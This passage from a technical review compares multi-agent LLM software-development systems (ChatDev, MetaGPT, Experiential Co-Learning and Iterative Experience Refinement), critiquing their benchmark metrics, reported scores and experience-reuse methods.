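| A game that never notices a diagonal win | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A board that accepts stones but has no winner and no restart | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A correct game with one harmless "pass" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

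The second program does the wrong thing and the third has about half the features, yet both get the same score as the first, which is correct. The fourth scores lowest, although a customer could not tell it from the first. Hu and colleagues show a similar case where the generated software met 2 of 13 requirements but had an indirect score of 0.89.

Consistency scores have varied little in practice. Yin and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on all of SRDD with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much later model than GPT-3.5. Executability ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 and completeness from 0.53 to 0.86, while consistency stayed between 0.71 and 0.85, with most frameworks at 0.77 to 0.81. One framework, Trae, had a consistency score of 0.81 in each of SRDD's five areas. When OpenBMB reran the original ChatDev on GPT-4o, completeness rose from 0.56 to 0.967, while consistency was 0.7916, slightly below the GPT-3.5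 figure.

The consistency score can even rise as fewer programs run. Yin and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a single agent that revises its approach from one iteration to the next. Over three iterations, the share of its programs that ran fell from 0.90 to 0.37 to 0.26, while consistency rose from 0.71 to 0.78 to 0.79. A sensible control would be to score each program against a request for a different program. If a timer scored 0.75 against a request for a recipe book, a score of 0.80 against the request it was written for would be little evidence that it matched that request.

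Hu and colleagues checked the metrics against human judgments. They wrote 53 tasks, all games or websites, with 616 requirements and an automatic test for each. Two engineers then spent about four hours each trying out the programs that four systems had produced and recording which requirements they met. The automatic tests correlated with the engineers' verdicts at 0.9922, consistency at 0.2583 and quality at 0.3041. If these correlations rest on the sixteen averages in the comparison (four systems, four groups of tasks), values around 0.3 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tests had an advantage because Hu and colleagues wrote them for these requirements, but that doesn't make the other two metrics more accurate. ChatDev's lead also looks different on the tests. It met 62.67% of the basic website requirements, compared with 62.90% for GPT-4o mini on its own, and 53.63% of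 the basic game requirements, compared with 42.76%.

Other researchers have reached the same view without an experiment. Zeng and colleagues call such metrics "superficial", because searching for "TODO", computing a vector similarity and checking that the program does not crash are all indirect measures. Liu and colleagues list SRDD as using heuristic indicators without execution, which is a little unfair, since measuring executability requires running the program.

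Qian and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They argue that function-level tests can't simply be reused for whole interactive programs, which, unlike single functions, have no known correct output for each input, and that having people check the programs is impractical for a large dataset. They say later evaluations should cover functionality, robustness, safety and ease of use. They also warn that others may overestimate what the agents can do. Given a vague request for a Snake game, the agents build a very basic one, and an information management system may return fixed values written into the code instead of reading from a database. Such a system contains no "TODO" and runs without errors, so it would get full marks for completeness and executability. Qian and colleagues consider the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex applications.

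The defence holds for SRDD as written, because no test can settle what "manage words" means, but it does not hold for interactive programs in general. Liu and colleagues test web applications with a script that types, clicks and drags as a user would. Every generated program has a different layout, so their requirements specify fixed identifiers for the buttons and fields, which let the script find them in any version. These tests take work to prepare. Five testing experts reviewed the test scenarios, and the finished benchmark has 46 projects, compared with 1,200 requests in SRDD.

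## MetaGPT: roles that exchange documents instead of chatting

MetaGPT also simulates a software company, but instead of holding conversations, each agent reads certain documents, writes one of its own in a fixed format and passes it on. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, took the idea from standard operating procedures, the written rules companies use to get the same result each time they do a routine job. The five roles are product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer, and they work in that order.

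### One project, document by document

Hong and colleagues print the documents from a demonstration in which the team plans a colour meter, a small tool that shows the amounts of red, green and blue at a point on the screen.

The product manager first writes a product requirements document. It restates the request and sets three goals, such as updating the values in real time. It then gives three user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants and why, and describes competing products and their weaknesses. One popular colour picker for Windows, for example, lacks real-time updates. The document also lists requirements for the later roles. The product manager can search the web while it works.

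The architect turns the requirements into a system design. For the colour meter, it chooses the tkinter library for the window and Pillow for reading the pixel under the mouse. It names four files, defines the classes and their methods, and draws a diagram of the order of calls between them. The format has a heading for anything unclear, where the architect writes that the requirement is clear. An agent in MetaGPT can record a doubt there, whereas ChatDev's assistant would ask its partner.

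The project manager makes each file a separate task. The engineer writes the files from the architect's definitions, and the QA engineer writes unit tests, which are small programs that call one part of the code and check the result.

The printed example is inconsistent, however. The user's request and the finished application are both for a drawing program, but the engineer's file is a button that opens a colour chooser, with no code for reading pixels from the screen. Hong and colleagues probably combined documents from two projects by mistake. If everything did come from one run, the product manager changed the request and the engineer ignored the design. The two printed tests check that the colour starts as black and that the program stores a new colour, but neither presses the button. Both would also fail as printed, because the line that should import the class under test is only a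 comment.

### The message pool

Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect subscribes to the requirements document and can ignore test reports. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived, so the engineer waits for the design and the task list.

Five roles can form ten pairs, and if every pair had to exchange information directly, an agent might have to explain the same requirements several times. With the pool, the agent writes the document only once. Subscriptions also keep irrelevant text out of an agent's context window, but a document that three roles need still takes up space in three context windows.

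### Running the code

The first versions of MetaGPT relied on agents to review the code, but they overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added a loop in which the engineer writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then corrects the code and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

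ChatDev also runs its programs, but it looks for error messages. A colour meter that swapped red and blue would run without errors but fail a unit test that expected pure red for a red pixel. The weakness of MetaGPT's loop is that the engineer writes the code and the tests, so if it misreads the design, it is likely to repeat the mistake in both.

### Documents or dialogue

Hong and colleagues compare conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people whisper it down a line. They also want to prevent idle talk, such as an architect agent asking a product manager whether it has had lunch. A required document format leaves little room for chat and makes a missing section easy to notice.

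Qian and colleagues see the fixed format as a limitation. They say MetaGPT's agents respond to static instructions that human experts wrote in advance, while ChatDev's agents propose solutions and keep revising them. The advantage is clearest in code review. ChatDev's reviewer found that the Gomoku draft's method for identifying the winner was unfinished. A design document can specify that method, but the architect writes the document before the code exists, so it can't show that the programmer left the method empty.

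The two systems are more alike than this argument suggests. MetaGPT's engineer also reacts to existing code, through its tests, and ChatDev's conversations also start from templates that people wrote. They differ most in what the programmer receives after the design phase. ChatDev passes on the customer's request and a few decisions, such as using Python, while MetaGPT passes on a full specification.

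A longer specification helps only if it is correct and the engineer follows it. Requiring a list of files does not ensure that the engineer creates them. When Liu and colleagues later tested MetaGPT on detailed requirements, it met almost none of them, partly because the product manager rewrote the requirements and the engineer ignored the architect's file structure.

### Results on short functions

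Hong and colleagues first tested MetaGPT on two public sets of short programming tasks. HumanEval has 164 Python functions to write, and MBPP has 427 basic Python tasks. Both come with tests. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

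where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With five attempts, two of them correct, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The final score is the average over all problems.

MetaGPT reached a pass@1 of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, the best results at the time. The code-running loop contributed 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points, respectively.

The main comparison on HumanEval uses OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone, which puts MetaGPT 18.9 points ahead. But when Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves five times, it averaged 81.2% once they extracted the code from its replies with a simple text search. MetaGPT scored 81.7% without the loop that runs its code, a difference of less than one problem in 164. Almost all of its remaining lead therefore came from running the code, which a single agent can also do.

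The HumanEval score has not held up well in other set-ups. Liu and colleagues ran the official software with GPT-4o and measured a pass rate of about 50%. Nearly 30% of the outputs did not use the required function name.

### Results on small applications

To evaluate complete programs, Hong and colleagues created SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks that range from a snake game to a program that transcribes music from audio. People rated each program's executability from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). They also counted the human revision cost, the number of corrections a person has to make by hand, such as fixing an import or a class name. Each correction covers up to three lines.

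The comparison with other systems covered seven of the 70 tasks: five well-known games, a viewer for Excel files and a customer database. The general agent frameworks AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse scored 1 on every task. ChatDev averaged 2.25 and MetaGPT 3.75, though a task-by-task table gives averages of 2.1 and 3.9. In that table, both systems scored 4 on the Excel viewer, but on two of the games, 2048 and a brick breaker, ChatDev scored 1 and MetaGPT 4.

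On these tasks, the code-running loop mainly saved people from making small repairs. It cut the average number of human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83, but raised executability only from 3.67 to 3.75. With the loop, MetaGPT used 27% more tokens and took 38 seconds longer.

Without the loop, MetaGPT averaged 3.36 across all 70 tasks, so the seven tasks may have suited it better than the rest. Hong and colleagues excluded programs that scored 1 from the revision count for the full set, which implies that some programs failed completely.

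The MetaGPT paper also tests the team with roles removed. An engineer alone scored 1.0, needed 10 corrections per program and cost $0.92. Adding the product manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding the architect as well raised it to 2.5. With the project manager too, the team scored 4.0, needed 2.5 corrections and cost $1.39. These differences are large, but they come from only two tasks. An engineer agent designed to work from a specification is also a poor substitute for a single model given a prompt written for the whole job.

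### Why each paper's own system won

In 2024 Qian and colleagues published the opposite result, with ChatDev well ahead of MetaGPT.

| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 from SoftwareDev | Short requests from SRDD |
| Model | GPT-4 for MetaGPT, not stated for ChatDev | GPT-3.5 for both |
| Main measure | Human rating, 1 to 4 | Automatic quality score, 0 to 1 |
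| ChatDev's score | 2.25 | 0.3953 |
| MetaGPT's score | 3.75 | 0.1523 |
| ChatDev's tokens | 19,292 | 22,949 |
| MetaGPT's tokens | 31,255 | 29,279 |
| ChatDev's lines of code | 77.5 | 144 |
| MetaGPT's lines of code | 251.4 | 153 |

MetaGPT used more tokens than ChatDev in both tests. The tests' quality results differ, probably for several reasons, and the model is likely one of them. On five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT's executability fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Long documents in strict formats may be harder for a weak model to handle than a short exchange about one file. If so, using GPT-3.5 would have put MetaGPT at a disadvantage in Qian and colleagues' test.

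The tasks differ too. Three of the seven SoftwareDev prompts specify the libraries to use, and the customer database prompt also names the database file and the fields to store. With only seven tasks, a change of two points on one game would move a system's average by almost 0.3.

The measures also reward different things. Qian and colleagues' quality score penalises even harmless placeholders, which a human rater would probably not notice. Hong and colleagues measured productivity in tokens per line of code, where lower is better, and MetaGPT used 124.3 to ChatDev's 248.9. This measure favours long programs even if the extra lines do nothing useful.

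Each team also knew its own system best. Qian and colleagues gave all the systems the same settings, although MetaGPT normally varies its temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Hong and colleagues do not say whether their raters knew which system had written each program. But the human judges in Qian and colleagues' test also preferred ChatDev's programs, so the automatic score alone does not explain ChatDev's win.

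### A later test of both systems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, ran the published versions of both systems, changing only what was necessary to connect them to newer models. Their 125 tasks are use cases from a tourism system, eTour, and a school system, SMOS. Each use case is a structured description of how a user carries out one operation, including the conditions before and after it. A language model wrote tests from the original code, and Chen and colleagues kept the 2,141 that the original code passed. Three developers also rated the output for 20 use cases on a four-point scale like MetaGPT's.

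| Use cases and model | Tests passed, ChatDev | Tests passed, MetaGPT | Rating, ChatDev | Rating, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.40% | 18.71% | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| SMOS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.74% | 12.89% | 2.46 | 2.26 |
| eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.52% | 20.01% | 2.90 | 2.46 |
| SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.80% | 16.01% | 2.60 | 2.03 |

The developers rated ChatDev higher in all four rows, so human ratings alone do not explain MetaGPT's earlier win. On the tests, ChatDev did clearly better with Gemini, while neither system did consistently better with DeepSeek. More importantly, both systems failed at least three quarters of the tests. With DeepSeek, MetaGPT wrote the most code of the systems compared, about 450 lines per use case, but passed only 16% to 20% of the tests.

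These results also weaken the idea that a detailed specification is enough. The use cases are much more detailed than a request for a Snake game, yet MetaGPT's documents gave it no clear advantage. Chen and colleagues' system, TraceDev, also works through documents, but one of its agents links each requirement to a part of the design and each part of the design to a code file, and sends the work back if a link is missing. TraceDev passed between 44.78% and 56.82% of the tests. This suggests that documents are more useful when something checks each one against the next, although Chen and colleagues were testing their own system and had set its retry limits using about a fifth of the same use cases.

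### From research project to product

DeepWisdom, the Shenzhen company behind MetaGPT, turned it into a commercial service called MGX. MetaGPT's package page gives the launch date as 19 February 2025. Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms* reports the company's figures of about 500,000 registered users within a month and more than 10,000 generated applications a day by September 2025. In January 2026 DeepWisdom renamed the service Atoms. Atoms still divides work among roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer, but it also supplies login, databases, payments and hosting, which the 2023 system left to the user.

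## Experiential Co-Learning: reusing steps from past projects

ChatDev and MetaGPT start every project from scratch. ChatDev's long-term memory ends with the project, so agents that have built ten countdown timers plan the next one as if they had never built any. They can also repeat mistakes. If a programmer agent forgets to import a module and a tester helps it find the fault, neither has a record of the repair when the next program crashes in the same way.

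Experiential Co-Learning, which the ChatDev team presented in December 2023, adds an instruction or a program from a similar past project to the agents' prompts as an example. Despite the name, the backbone model's parameters stay the same. OpenBMB added the method to the released ChatDev software on 25 January 2024.

The method has three modules. Co-tracking records a set of training projects, co-memorizing selects useful steps from the records, and co-reasoning supplies those steps to agents working on new requests.

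### Co-tracking: recording a project

An instructor and an assistant, such as the reviewer and the programmer, first work through the training requests in ChatDev's usual way, with at most five rounds per phase. The system saves every instruction and every complete program that the assistant returns. This record is the project's trajectory. If r₀ is the starting state, normally an empty program, iⱼ the instruction in round *j* and rⱼ the program that results, the trajectory is a chain:

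r₀ —i₁→ r₁ —i₂→ r₂ … —iₙ→ rₙ

### Co-memorizing: merging and scoring the versions

Agents do not improve a program at every step. The ChatDev team saw them return to a version they had already replaced, and turn a working program into one that no longer compiled, so a memory that stored every step would include these steps too.

The system therefore looks for repeated versions first. It computes a hash of each program with MD5, a standard function that turns text of any length into a short string. Identical programs always get the same hash, so the system can merge versions with matching hashes into one node. The chain then becomes the task execution graph, in which a return to an old version appears as a loop, and the shortest path from start to finish leaves the loop out. The match must be exact, so a program that returns to its old behaviour but has one extra blank line counts as a new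 version.

In the test projects that agents completed without stored experience, they took 4.80 steps on average but went through only 3.95 different versions of the program, so at least 0.85 steps per project led to a version that already existed. Some of those steps were harmless, because ChatDev ends a conversation about code once two rounds in a row leave the program unchanged.

Each version then gets a score:

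ω(rⱼ) = sim(rⱼ, task) × sim(rⱼ, rₙ) × [rⱼ compiles]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and the bracket equals 1 if the program compiles and 0 otherwise. A version scores well if it compiles and resembles both the request and the final program. The middle factor assumes that the project ended well. If the last round removed a useful feature, the score favours versions that lack it.

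A shortcut is a direct step from one version, rᵢ, to a later one, rⱼ, that the agents never took in a single round. The system stores it if it meets four conditions:

- rᵢ and rⱼ both lie on the shortest path.
- The recorded steps lead from rᵢ to rⱼ.
- No single recorded instruction leads straight from rᵢ to rⱼ.
- The gain, ω(rⱼ) − ω(rᵢ), is at least a threshold ε.

Since nobody gave an instruction for this jump, a language model writes one afterwards. The paper describes no check that the new instruction fits the change.

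The ChatDev team preferred shortcuts to recorded steps because the backbone model had produced each recorded step in one go, so an example of that step would teach it little. A shortcut shows the model how to do in one round what previously took several.

### A worked example

Suppose two agents build a countdown timer with an alarm, and the empty starting program has a score of 0. All the similarities in this example are invented.

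| Version | What the programmer did | Similarity to request | Similarity to final version | Compiles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Nothing yet | – | – | – | 0 |
| r₁ | Wrote a window that counts down | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.684 |
| r₂ | Added a colour theme | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.629 |
| r₃ | Removed the theme, which restored r₁ exactly | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.684 |
| r₄ | Added the alarm, with a syntax error | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
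| r₅ | Corrected the error | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.800 |

The versions r₁ and r₃ have the same hash, so they merge, and the colour theme becomes a loop. The shortest path is r₀ → r₁ → r₄ → r₅. It contains three pairs of versions that are not neighbours:

- From r₀ to r₄ the gain is 0, because r₄ does not compile.
- From r₀ to r₅ the gain is 0.800.
- From r₁ to r₅ the gain is 0.800 − 0.684 = 0.116.

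With a threshold of 0.10, the jumps from r₀ to r₅ and from r₁ to r₅ are kept. For the jump from r₁, the model might write the instruction "Add an alarm that sounds when the countdown reaches zero". A later team with a silent timer could then see how to add the alarm without first making the same syntax error.

Correcting the syntax error, from r₄ to r₅, also gains 0.800, but the system discards this step because the two versions are neighbours. Later programmers will therefore find no example of how to repair the error and have to rely on the correct program in the pool to avoid it.

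### An unexplained threshold

The ChatDev team set the threshold at 0.90, not 0.10. At 0.90, the example yields no shortcuts, and a real project seems unlikely to yield many. A version's score cannot exceed its similarity to the request, because the other two factors are at most 1. ChatDev's programs had an average similarity of 0.79 to their requests, so even a jump from an empty program to a typical finished one gains only about 0.79. To gain 0.90, the final program would have to match the request unusually closely, and the starting version would have to score near zero, which in practice means it is empty or broken.

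Yet the training projects produced 537 shortcuts. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Experience Refinement of Software-Developing Agents*, even used the same formula with a threshold of 0.95. The software may rescale the scores before applying the threshold, or treat the threshold as a share of the largest gain in a project, but neither paper describes such a step.

Anyone who wants to rebuild the method needs to know the threshold, because it determines whether the memory contains modest improvements to working programs or only jumps from empty or broken ones. This uncertainty does not affect the test results, which measure the effect of whatever the memory contained.

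### Co-reasoning: two experience pools

A shortcut has a starting version, an instruction and a resulting version. The system splits it into two pairs and stores each in a separate experience pool. The instructor's pool pairs the starting version with the instruction, so the instructor can search by version and retrieve an instruction. The assistant's pool pairs the instruction with the resulting version, so the assistant can search by instruction and retrieve a version.

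The split follows from what each agent has in front of it when its turn comes. The instructor is looking at a program and has to write an instruction, so it needs examples that go from a program to an instruction. The assistant has just received an instruction and has to write a program, so its examples go the other way. In round *j* + 1 of a new project:

i*ⱼ₊₁ = I(rⱼ, k(rⱼ, M_I))

r*ⱼ₊₁ = A(rⱼ, k(i*ⱼ₊₁, M_A))

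M_I and M_A are the two pools, and k(q, M) returns the stored items that best match the query *q*. The star marks an instruction or program that an agent wrote with the help of an example.

Suppose a customer later asks for a kitchen timer, and the programmer has written one that counts down in silence. The instructor searches its pool with that program, finds the old silent timer and reads the instruction to add an alarm. It then writes a similar instruction for the kitchen timer. The assistant searches its own pool with the new instruction, finds the finished version of the old timer and uses it as an example. By default, each search returns one example.

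The assistant's example leaves out the starting version of the program, so the programmer can see a complete timer that satisfied the instruction "add an alarm" but not which lines changed. That makes it easier to imitate the whole timer than to learn how to add the alarm.

### Results

*Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* tests the method on SRDD, which it calls NLDD. The ChatDev team used 800 requests to build the experience pools, 200 to choose settings and 200 for the final test. Every system ran on GPT-3.5.

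| | ChatDev | Co-Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.6131 | 0.9497 |
| Executability | 0.6890 | 0.9400 |
| Consistency | 0.7909 | 0.7970 |
| Quality, in the main results table | 0.3340 | 0.7100 |
| Quality, in the text and the ablation study | 0.4267 | 0.7304 |
| Seconds per program | 148.2 | 122.8 |

The paper reports two pairs of quality scores and doesn't explain why they differ. Multiplying the three averages gives roughly the lower pair. The higher pair would make sense if the team had scored each program separately and then averaged the scores. In that case, about 92% of Co-Learning's programs and 54% of ChatDev's would have been both complete and able to run.

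ChatDev's score also varies. Qian and colleagues had measured its quality at 0.3953, with the same average time per program. Dang and colleagues later scored ChatDev at 0.4665 and Co-Learning at only 0.5775. The stored experience raises quality by 24%, 71% or 113%, depending on which pair of scores is compared, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

GPT-4 and thirty computer science researchers also compared the programs in pairs, and Co-Learning had the highest average win rate with both. Co-memorizing keeps versions that compile and resemble their request, and the automatic quality score measures much the same properties, so these comparisons are useful support.

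### Where the gain comes from

More than half of the gain comes from programs with fewer placeholders. With Experiential Co-Learning, about 67 more of the 200 test programs had no placeholders than with ChatDev, and about 50 more could run. The quality score is the product of completeness, executability and consistency, so one can compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, completeness accounts for 58% of the increase, executability for 41% and consistency for 1%.

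The examples in the assistant's pool may explain this. They are programs that compile and resemble the final version of a project, so a model that tends to write "TODO" sees a finished program. If so, the benefit should shrink with better models, which leave fewer gaps. On GPT-4o, the original ChatDev wrote more complete programs without any pools than Co-Learning did on GPT-3.5.

The ablation study helps to separate the parts. It removes one agent's pool, or changes what the pools contain.

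| Version | Stored examples (instructor, assistant) | Different program versions | Steps | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 537, 537 | 2.31 | 3.01 | 0.7304 |
| Assistant's pool only | 0, 537 | 3.35 | 3.89 | 0.6840 |
| Instructor's pool only | 537, 0 | 4.44 | 5.04 | 0.5305 |
| No pools | 0, 0 | 3.95 | 4.80 | 0.4267 |
| Neighbouring versions instead of shortcuts | 1,604, 1,604 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 0.6398 |
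| Longest shortcut only | 332, 332 | 2.87 | 3.52 | 0.6752 |
| Shortcuts without merging versions | 605, 605 | 2.70 | 3.44 | 0.6821 |

Experience helps far more when the assistant has it than when the instructor does. With only the assistant's pool, the agents achieve 85% of the full method's gain over using no pools, compared with 34% with only the instructor's pool. The ChatDev team concludes that the assistant's role matters more, but an equally good explanation is that the assistant's examples contain complete programs, while the instructor's lead only to a sentence of advice. Projects also take more steps (5.04) when only the instructor has experience, possibly because the instructor asks for changes that the assistant fails to make correctly the first time.

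The longest shortcut runs from the start of a project to its end, so it is little more than a finished program with an instruction that describes it. The 332 examples of this kind raised quality to 0.6752 and produced 82% of the full gain. The ChatDev team focuses on the remaining shortfall and argues that the model cannot follow a single jump over the whole project, but the size of the gain from finished programs alone is more striking.

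Even ordinary recorded steps work fairly well. The team tested a variant that stores steps between neighbouring program versions, provided the versions compile, and considers it equivalent to an earlier method called ExpeL. With three times as many examples as the full method, it scored 0.6398, which is 70% of the full method's gain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from showing the agents past work at all, and choosing shortcuts over ordinary steps adds about 0.09. With consistency near 0.80, that is equivalent to about 23 more good programs out of 200, which is probably a real difference.

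Merging identical versions adds less, about 0.05, or a dozen programs. The table gives one average per version and doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs, so repeating the experiment could change the 0.05 considerably.

The ablation study doesn't test a single agent. GPT-Engineer scored 0.1363, and the ChatDev team takes Co-Learning's higher score as evidence for dividing the work among agents, but GPT-Engineer had no examples to work from. A fairer comparison would be with a single model given the request and the most similar finished program from the training set. The assistant, which also writes code, gains so much from its pool alone that such a model could well close much of the gap.

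### Familiar kinds of request

The test requests are new to the agents, but they cover the same kinds of program as the training requests. The ChatDev team kept SRDD's 40 subcategories balanced when it split the data, so each has about 20 training requests and 5 test requests. The 537 shortcuts average about 13 per subcategory, so an agent that has to write a to-do list program can probably find another one in its pool.

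This is a realistic situation for someone who builds many similar programs, and human programmers routinely reuse old code. But the result is weak evidence that the agents have acquired a general skill, such as how to repair a program. One could test this by removing whole subcategories from the training set, so that a request for a to-do list could only retrieve games and calculators. If quality stayed near 0.73, the agents would be learning something more general than how to adapt a similar program.

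Another useful control would be to give the agents a randomly chosen example. The team came close to this when it varied the minimum similarity required of a retrieved example from 0 to 1. The setting made little difference, because the best match usually had a similarity above 0.85 and most cut-offs therefore rejected nothing. A similarity of 0.85 is also weaker evidence of a close match than it sounds, since the embeddings give an average program a similarity of about 0.80 to its own request.

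The team also varied the number of examples from one to five for each type of search. The default was one each, but one example from the search by code and two from the search by text worked best, and adding more brought no further benefit.

When it reused steps from past projects, ChatDev still tended to write the simplest program that fit a vague request, and a stored example may itself be such a program.

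### What the experience costs

Co-Learning takes 25.4 seconds (17%) less per project than ChatDev. The number of steps falls by more, from 4.80 to 3.01 (37%), probably in part because the design conversations take place regardless of what is in the pools.

The saving of 25.4 seconds per project does not account for the time and tokens spent on the 800 training projects. If each used as much as the average ChatDev project, together they took about 18 million tokens and 33 hours of running time, though less time would have passed if several ran at once. The agents would need to complete almost 4,700 new projects to save that much running time, so better programs are the main reason to build the pools.

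*Experiential Co-Learning of Software-Developing Agents* reports no token counts for the new projects. Token use could rise or fall, since the agents exchange fewer messages but each message carries extra examples, and the assistant's example is a whole program. In *ExpWeaver*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) list "substantial token overhead" among the main weaknesses of methods that paste past experience into the context window, and propose a method that does not depend on adding the experience as text.

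The pools also stay fixed once the training projects end. Nothing removes a poor shortcut, even if agents keep retrieving it, and later projects add no new shortcuts.

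## Iterative Experience Refinement: updating and pruning the stored experience

Co-Learning's pools stay fixed, so they hold only the work of agents that had no examples to follow, and such agents leave placeholders in roughly four programs out of ten. The better programs that teams write with the help of the pools are never added. The pools may also contain nothing suitable for an unfamiliar kind of request.

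In Iterative Experience Refinement (IER), which Dang and colleagues proposed in 2024, agents add to a pool of stored experience as they work, and the system later discards most of what they added.

### Six batches of requests

Dang and colleagues divide SRDD's 1,200 requests into six batches of 200, each with the same mix of subcategories. Agents work through a batch much as in Co-Learning's tests, but their projects also produce new shortcuts. Experience passes from batch to batch but not between projects in the same batch.

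Let Tᵢ be batch *i*, and let μ(E, T) be the pool of new shortcuts that agents produce when they work on batch T with the pool E as their source of examples. The process starts with an empty pool, E₀ = ∅. In the successive pattern, agents use only what the previous batch produced:

Eᵢ = μ(Eᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ)

In the cumulative pattern, they use everything that all earlier batches produced:

Eᵢ = μ(E₀ ∪ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ)

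Dang and colleagues give the starting condition as E₁ = ∅. But they explain that the second batch uses experience from the first, so the empty pool must be the one before batch 1.

Suppose that every batch produces 1,000 shortcuts. The first four batches then go like this:

| Batch | Successive pattern: agents search | Cumulative pattern: agents search | New pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | E₁ |
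| 2 | E₁ (1,000) | E₁ (1,000) | E₂ |
| 3 | E₂ (1,000) | E₁ and E₂ (2,000) | E₃ |
| 4 | E₃ (1,000) | E₁, E₂ and E₃ (3,000) | E₄ |

The two patterns are identical until batch 3. After that, even pools with the same label differ, because the agents that produced them had different examples.

Suppose a project in batch 1 leaves a shortcut for adding an alarm to a silent timer. A team in batch 2 can retrieve it under either pattern. By batch 4, a team can retrieve it only under the cumulative pattern, and under the successive pattern it can find a similar shortcut only if batch 3 produced one. Using a shortcut successfully can prevent a project from leaving a new one. If a team in batch 2 uses the example to write a complete timer in a single step, its project contains no two non-adjacent versions, so it leaves no shortcut.

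The new requests are always of familiar kinds, as in Co-Learning's test, so the experiment shows only whether agents can improve on their own earlier examples.

### Two rules for discarding shortcuts

The cumulative pool grows with every batch, and many of its shortcuts are poor or never used. Dang and colleagues therefore discard some of them in a step they call experience elimination.

The first rule comes from Co-Learning. A shortcut stays if its gain in score, called information gain, is at least 0.95.

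The second rule looks at how often agents retrieved each shortcut. Let f(e) be the number of times that agents retrieved shortcut *e*, and rank the shortcuts from most to least retrieved. The shortcut at rank *r* stays if

(f(e₁) + f(e₂) + … + f(eᵣ)) / (all retrievals) ≤ θ,

where θ is 0.95. Say a pool holds 20 shortcuts, and agents retrieved nine of them 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times, for a total of 100. The first six account for 95 retrievals and stay. The other three go, along with the eleven that nobody retrieved.

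Write G(E) for the shortcuts in a pool that pass the information gain rule and F(E) for those that pass the frequency rule. From the third batch on, the combined method is

Eᵢ = μ(G(Eᵢ₋₁) ∪ F(Eᵢ₋₂), Tᵢ).

The rules apply to different batches because the system can calculate a gain immediately, but can count retrievals only after another batch has used the pool. Agents in batch 4 therefore search the high-gain shortcuts from batch 3 and the shortcuts from batch 2 that agents in batch 3 retrieved often. Taken literally, the formula has dropped everything from batch 1 by batch 4. Yet Dang and colleagues recommend elimination especially for the cumulative pattern, which is meant to keep old experience.

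A shortcut has to pass only one of the two rules, so a poor example can be kept because searches return it often. How often they return it depends on how closely it resembles the query, not on whether the resulting program was any good.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested a rule that deletes records agents seldom retrieve, and also records that led to poor results when used as examples. They tried it with three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Storing every finished task gave worse results than keeping a fixed set of records. The health-record agent answered 13.04% of questions correctly when it stored everything, 16.89% with a fixed set of 100 records, and 38.86% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct one. When a new task resembled a stored one,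 the agents tended to produce a similar output, so they copied mistakes as well as good work. Combining checked additions with deletion gained 10 percentage points on average over storing everything. ChatDev's users have no correct answers to check against, and IER's compilation check is a much weaker substitute.

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, elimination reduced the pool from 8,053 shortcuts to 930, 11.5% of the original, and quality in each batch was comparable or better. But when a search returns only the closest matches, deleting shortcuts that no agent retrieves cannot make the programs worse. The result shows that agents were using a small part of the pool. It does not show that the rules are good at recognising useful examples, which a comparison with 930 shortcuts chosen at random would have tested. Elimination also saves little computing time, since a computer can compare a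 query with 8,000 embeddings in a fraction of a second.

### Results

The final comparison again used GPT-3.5 and the SRDD quality score.

| | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 0.7337 | 0.8040 | 0.7909 | 0.4665 | 148.2 |
| Co-Learning | 0.8442 | 0.8643 | 0.7915 | 0.5775 | 122.8 |
| IER, successive | 0.8744 | 0.9146 | 0.7968 | 0.6372 | 179.4 |
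| IER, cumulative | 0.8492 | 0.9347 | 0.7983 | 0.6337 | 181.6 |

All the completeness and executability figures in the table correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 199, so the table probably covers one batch with a program missing, not all 1,200 requests. If so, compared with Co-Learning, the successive pattern produced 6 more complete programs and 10 more that ran, and the cumulative pattern produced 1 more complete program and 14 more that ran. The two patterns differ in quality by 0.0035, which is less than the effect of one more program with a placeholder.

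Quality rose over the six batches under both patterns. The rise was steadier under the cumulative pattern, because each new batch changes only part of a large pool. The successive pattern replaces its whole pool with each batch, so it can reach higher scores, but a poor batch gives the next one poor examples. Dang and colleagues conclude that the successive pattern may give better results and the cumulative pattern more stable ones. The design makes this difference plausible, but one run of six batches per pattern is not enough to establish it.

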